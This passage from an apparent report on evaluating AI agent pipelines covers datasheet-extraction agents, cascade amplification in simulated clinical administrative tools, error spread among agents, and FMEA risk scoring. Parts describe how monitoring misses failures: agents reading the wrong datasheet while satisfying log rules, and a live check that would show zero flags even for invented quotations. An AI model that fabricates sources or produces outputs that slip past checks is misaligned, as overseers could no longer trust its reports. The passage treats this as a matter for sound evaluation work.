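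A harder test left the tools working but made them return either nothing or text from another component's datasheet. In 100 such runs with two models, the agents gave only eight answers, all wrong. Six accurately reported what was in the wrong datasheet. The log rules can't catch these cases because the agent made all the expected calls. Searching the right datasheet for the quoted source text caught all six, but an exact search would also reject a correct answer that paraphrased its source.

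Both instruments also depend on the datasheet being correct. Ye and Lin gradually narrowed the pressure range printed in one datasheet until it excluded the pressure that real sensors had measured. The agent's answers passed the fidelity test throughout.

| Problem | Fidelity score | Log rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right value, but the agent skipped the tools | Misses it | Catch it |
| Wrong value, read from the wrong datasheet | Catches it if the right value is known | Miss it |
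| Value matches the datasheet, but the datasheet is wrong | Misses it | Miss it |

The $426 million in the revenue example belongs in the last row, because it matches the press release it came from.

### No false flags in 207 runs

The log rules raised no flags on 207 ordinary runs with right values. If these runs were independent, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate, at 95% confidence, would be

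1 − 0.05^(1/207) ≈ 1.4%

But the 207 runs cover only 25 values, because three models looked up each value three times (18 runs failed the fidelity test and don't count). If one value appears so prominently on the first page that no agent needs to search for it, all nine runs on that value might break the verification rule together. If each value counts as a single trial, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

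Counting each combination of value and model as a trial gives 74 trials and a bound of 4.0%. The 11% figure is the safest of the three for a team that plans to extract new values, but it applies only to values like these 25, which Ye and Lin picked by hand.

The rules are also very easy to satisfy. All 207 runs used the search or the table extractor at least once, and the average was five times. A run will fail rules this easy only when something has gone badly wrong.

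A count of zero flags in Infineon's live service is even less informative. Only 14 of the 126 jobs the service had handled could have raised a flag, and none did. The live version also uses partly different rules. One of its checks searches the datasheet for the quoted source text but raises a flag only if the search crashes, not if the text is missing. The dashboard would therefore show zero flags from this check even if the quotations were invented.

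### Amplification and feedback loops

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) scores a group of AI tools by how their errors grow when the tools are used together. It simulates a primary-care office with 1,000 synthetic patients and tools for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. In place of real tools, it uses error rates and other effects from published studies, including a 28% error rate in triage and a shift of 8 percentage points towards more expensive visit codes.

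The study's cascade amplification factor is 1.0 when errors simply add up and above 1.0 when they grow faster than that. The study set a limit of 1.2 in advance.

| Simulated system | Amplification factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding | 0.503 | 0.458 to 0.540 |
| All five tools | 1.009 | 0.925 to 1.099 |
| All five tools, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032 to 2.486 |

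If the five tools' separate errors added up to 100, the combined total would be about 101 without the loop and 225 with it. The size of the increase depends on how strongly the simulation links referrals to scheduling. The intervals probably cover only the random variation between the simulation's 100 repetitions, so they don't indicate how closely a real office would match these figures.

A simple chain formula can't represent the loop because it gives each stage one chance to go wrong. *meta-pipe* (2026), a ten-stage system for reviewing medical research, notes that the formula can be too pessimistic when people correct errors along the way. With a loop, it can be too optimistic. A referral error may bring a patient back for another appointment, which passes through scheduling again and can cause further errors. If each error leads to an average of g new ones on each trip around the loop,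 the total per original error is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

for any g below 1. This is a much simpler model than the simulation, but it shows how quickly a loop can matter. The total is 2.2 when g is 0.55 and 5 when g is 0.8. When g is 1 or more, the errors grow without limit.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a similar condition for agents that read one another's messages. At first, an error spreads to more and more agents if

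β × ρ > δ

Here β is the probability that a message passes the error to the agent reading it, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the error in each round. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly messages feed back. It is 0 for a one-way chain, 1 for two agents that read each other's messages and 9 for ten agents that all read one another's. For decentralised systems, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With those values, two agents that read each other's messages are enough for an error to spread.

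A one-way chain never meets this condition, but it can still carry an error to the end, which a score for growth alone would miss. For layered systems, the estimate of β was 0.92, so an attempt to pass on the error succeeds 92% of the time.

The amplification factor also doesn't show how many errors the tools would make separately. Suppose the tools in one office would separately make 20 errors a week and have a factor of 2.245, for a total of about 45. In another office, they would separately make 200 and have a factor of 0.503, for a total of about 101. Only the first office exceeds the limit of 1.2, although the second has more than twice as many errors.

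The factor doesn't depend on detection either. If staff at the first office catch 44 of their 45 errors and staff at the second catch none of their 101, neither office's factor changes. A team could use the factor to find a dangerous loop, but would still need the escape probability to estimate cascade risk.

Studies of language-model agents define amplification differently. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) divides the last agent's hallucination score by the first agent's. The score measures how poorly reference facts support an agent's claims. In chains of three agents, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, an amplification factor of 0.644. Factual accuracy also fell over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the output improved on one measure but got slightly worse on the other. The 0.644 can't be compared with the 0.503 for documentation and coding, because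 the 0.503 compares the tools' combined errors with the sum of their separate errors.

*OrchestraBench* (2026) instead counts how many later stages a single planted error corrupts. For four of its five kinds of error, the average rose from 0.93 in three-stage pipelines to 4.67 in seven-stage ones. It rose because the longer pipelines had more stages to corrupt, not because amplification grew. The worst errors corrupted one stage in the shortest pipelines and five in the longest, and at every length the average was 91 to 93% of that maximum.

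The fifth kind, a tool error, corrupted no later stages at any pipeline length, because the agent redid the calculation by hand. In seven-stage pipelines, the average number of later stages corrupted would be about 3.7 across all five kinds. A tester could get any average from 0 to 5 on the same system by changing the mix of planted errors.

### The risk priority number

Engineers have long used a single score in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for finding the ways a product or process could fail. A team rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings:

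risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

The result ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, explains that an analysis can list hundreds of failures, more than a team has the resources to address.

Occurrence corresponds roughly to the rate of early errors, and difficulty of detection to the escape probability. Cascade risk has no counterpart to severity, so a badly formatted date counts the same as a dangerous drug dose if both are wrong outputs.

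Very different failures can have the same risk priority number. The failure descriptions below are made up. The last column gives each failure's rating under a newer method that the car industry adopted in 2019.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose, fairly common, almost always caught | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
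| Dangerous dose, uncommon, usually caught | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 | Low |
| Wrong test result, fairly common, usually caught | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 | Medium |
| Trivial formatting slip, fairly common, never caught | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |

The dose error in the top row depends on its check, as pipeline A does. If the check stopped working, its detection difficulty would rise from 2 to 10 and the product from 120 to 600. The formatting slip would stay at 120 because nothing currently catches it.

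The main mathematical objection is that the ratings are ranks, and as Wheeler (2011) points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, multiplication makes sense only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. A rank of 8 is higher than a rank of 4, but not necessarily twice as high. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe a hospital scale on which an occurrence rating of 8 meant about once a month and 9 meant once every three to four days. Moving from 8 to 9 therefore makes a failure roughly nine times as frequent but raises the product of the ratings by only an eighth.

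The effect of changing one rating also depends on the other two. A severity of 3 with other ratings of 8 and 8 gives a product of 192, as does a severity of 8 with other ratings of 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the product by 64 in the first case and by 24 in the second.

The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products, and 24 of the combinations multiply to 120. *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* describes a conventional rule that requires action only when the product exceeds 125. That rule would require no action on any of the 24, including the one for the common dangerous dose.

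Probabilities have a true zero, and 20% is twice 10%, so the objection to multiplying ranks doesn't apply to cascade risk. The product of the four factors is itself a probability, but it is the same for pipelines as different as A and B.

A score also can't include failures that nobody thought of. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' analyses of two antibiotics with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those involved omitted doses.

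In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German car industry association, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a rating called action priority (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its ratings for severity, occurrence and detection in a table and gets a priority of high, medium or low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must take action or document why the existing controls are good enough. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another standard for the method, also introduced action priority.

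In the table as Barsalou reproduces it, two of the 24 rating combinations with a product of 120 have high priority, ten have medium and twelve have low. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 sets of random ratings. Of the 3,199 sets with high priority, 249 had a product below 100, so a team that acted only on products of 100 or more would have skipped them. Real ratings aren't random, so the share of skipped failures could be quite different in practice.

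Action priority is still a single label, and it ranks what to do first rather than how large a risk is. It gives the uncommon dangerous dose the same low priority as the formatting slip. Wheeler suggests rating each aspect from 1 to 5 and writing the digits side by side, with severity first. This keeps all three ratings visible, but sorting by the code puts a failure coded 511 above one coded 455, even though the second is nearly as severe, happens constantly and escapes every check.

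### When a single score is useful

A single score can show someone who oversees 50 pipelines which one to look at first, when they don't have time to study a dozen measurements for each. A team also has to combine its measurements to decide whether to release a system. If it fixes the rule for combining them in advance, it can't pick the most flattering measurement afterwards. Picking afterwards would often reward a chance improvement, as happens when a team tests many thresholds without correcting for the number of tests.

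The score should estimate something people can check, such as the number of silent failures per 1,000 runs in a random audit. The quality score in the financial-report study did not do this, and it ranked the version with more planted errors above the one with fewer.

To follow a trend, the team also has to keep the test the same. When Ye and Lin repeated part of their study after an update to the tools, GPT-5.1 made more navigation calls on 10 of 11 comparable values, although its answers were still right. A score that penalised extra calls would have made the agent look worse, when the change was in the tools. A new answer key or a different mix of planted errors can also create a false trend.

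The separate measurements should stay next to the score, because two cases with the same score can need different repairs. This was true of runs in CHARM with the same weighted alarm score, and of the two forced changes that diverted System P about equally often.

Some measurements also need their own limits. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* describes a rule that treats a failure as high-risk if the product of its severity, occurrence and detectability scores is in the top quarter, or if its severity is at least 8. A severe failure therefore stays on the list even if it is rare or easy to detect.

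A team could set a similar release rule for pipelines A and B, allowing silent failures in at most 1.5% of runs and wrong answers before the check in at most 3%. Both pipelines meet the first limit, but A fails the second because 10% of its answers are wrong before the check. If the team releases A anyway, it could test the checker by planting 20 known errors every week. A working checker would catch about 18 of them, and a broken one would catch none.
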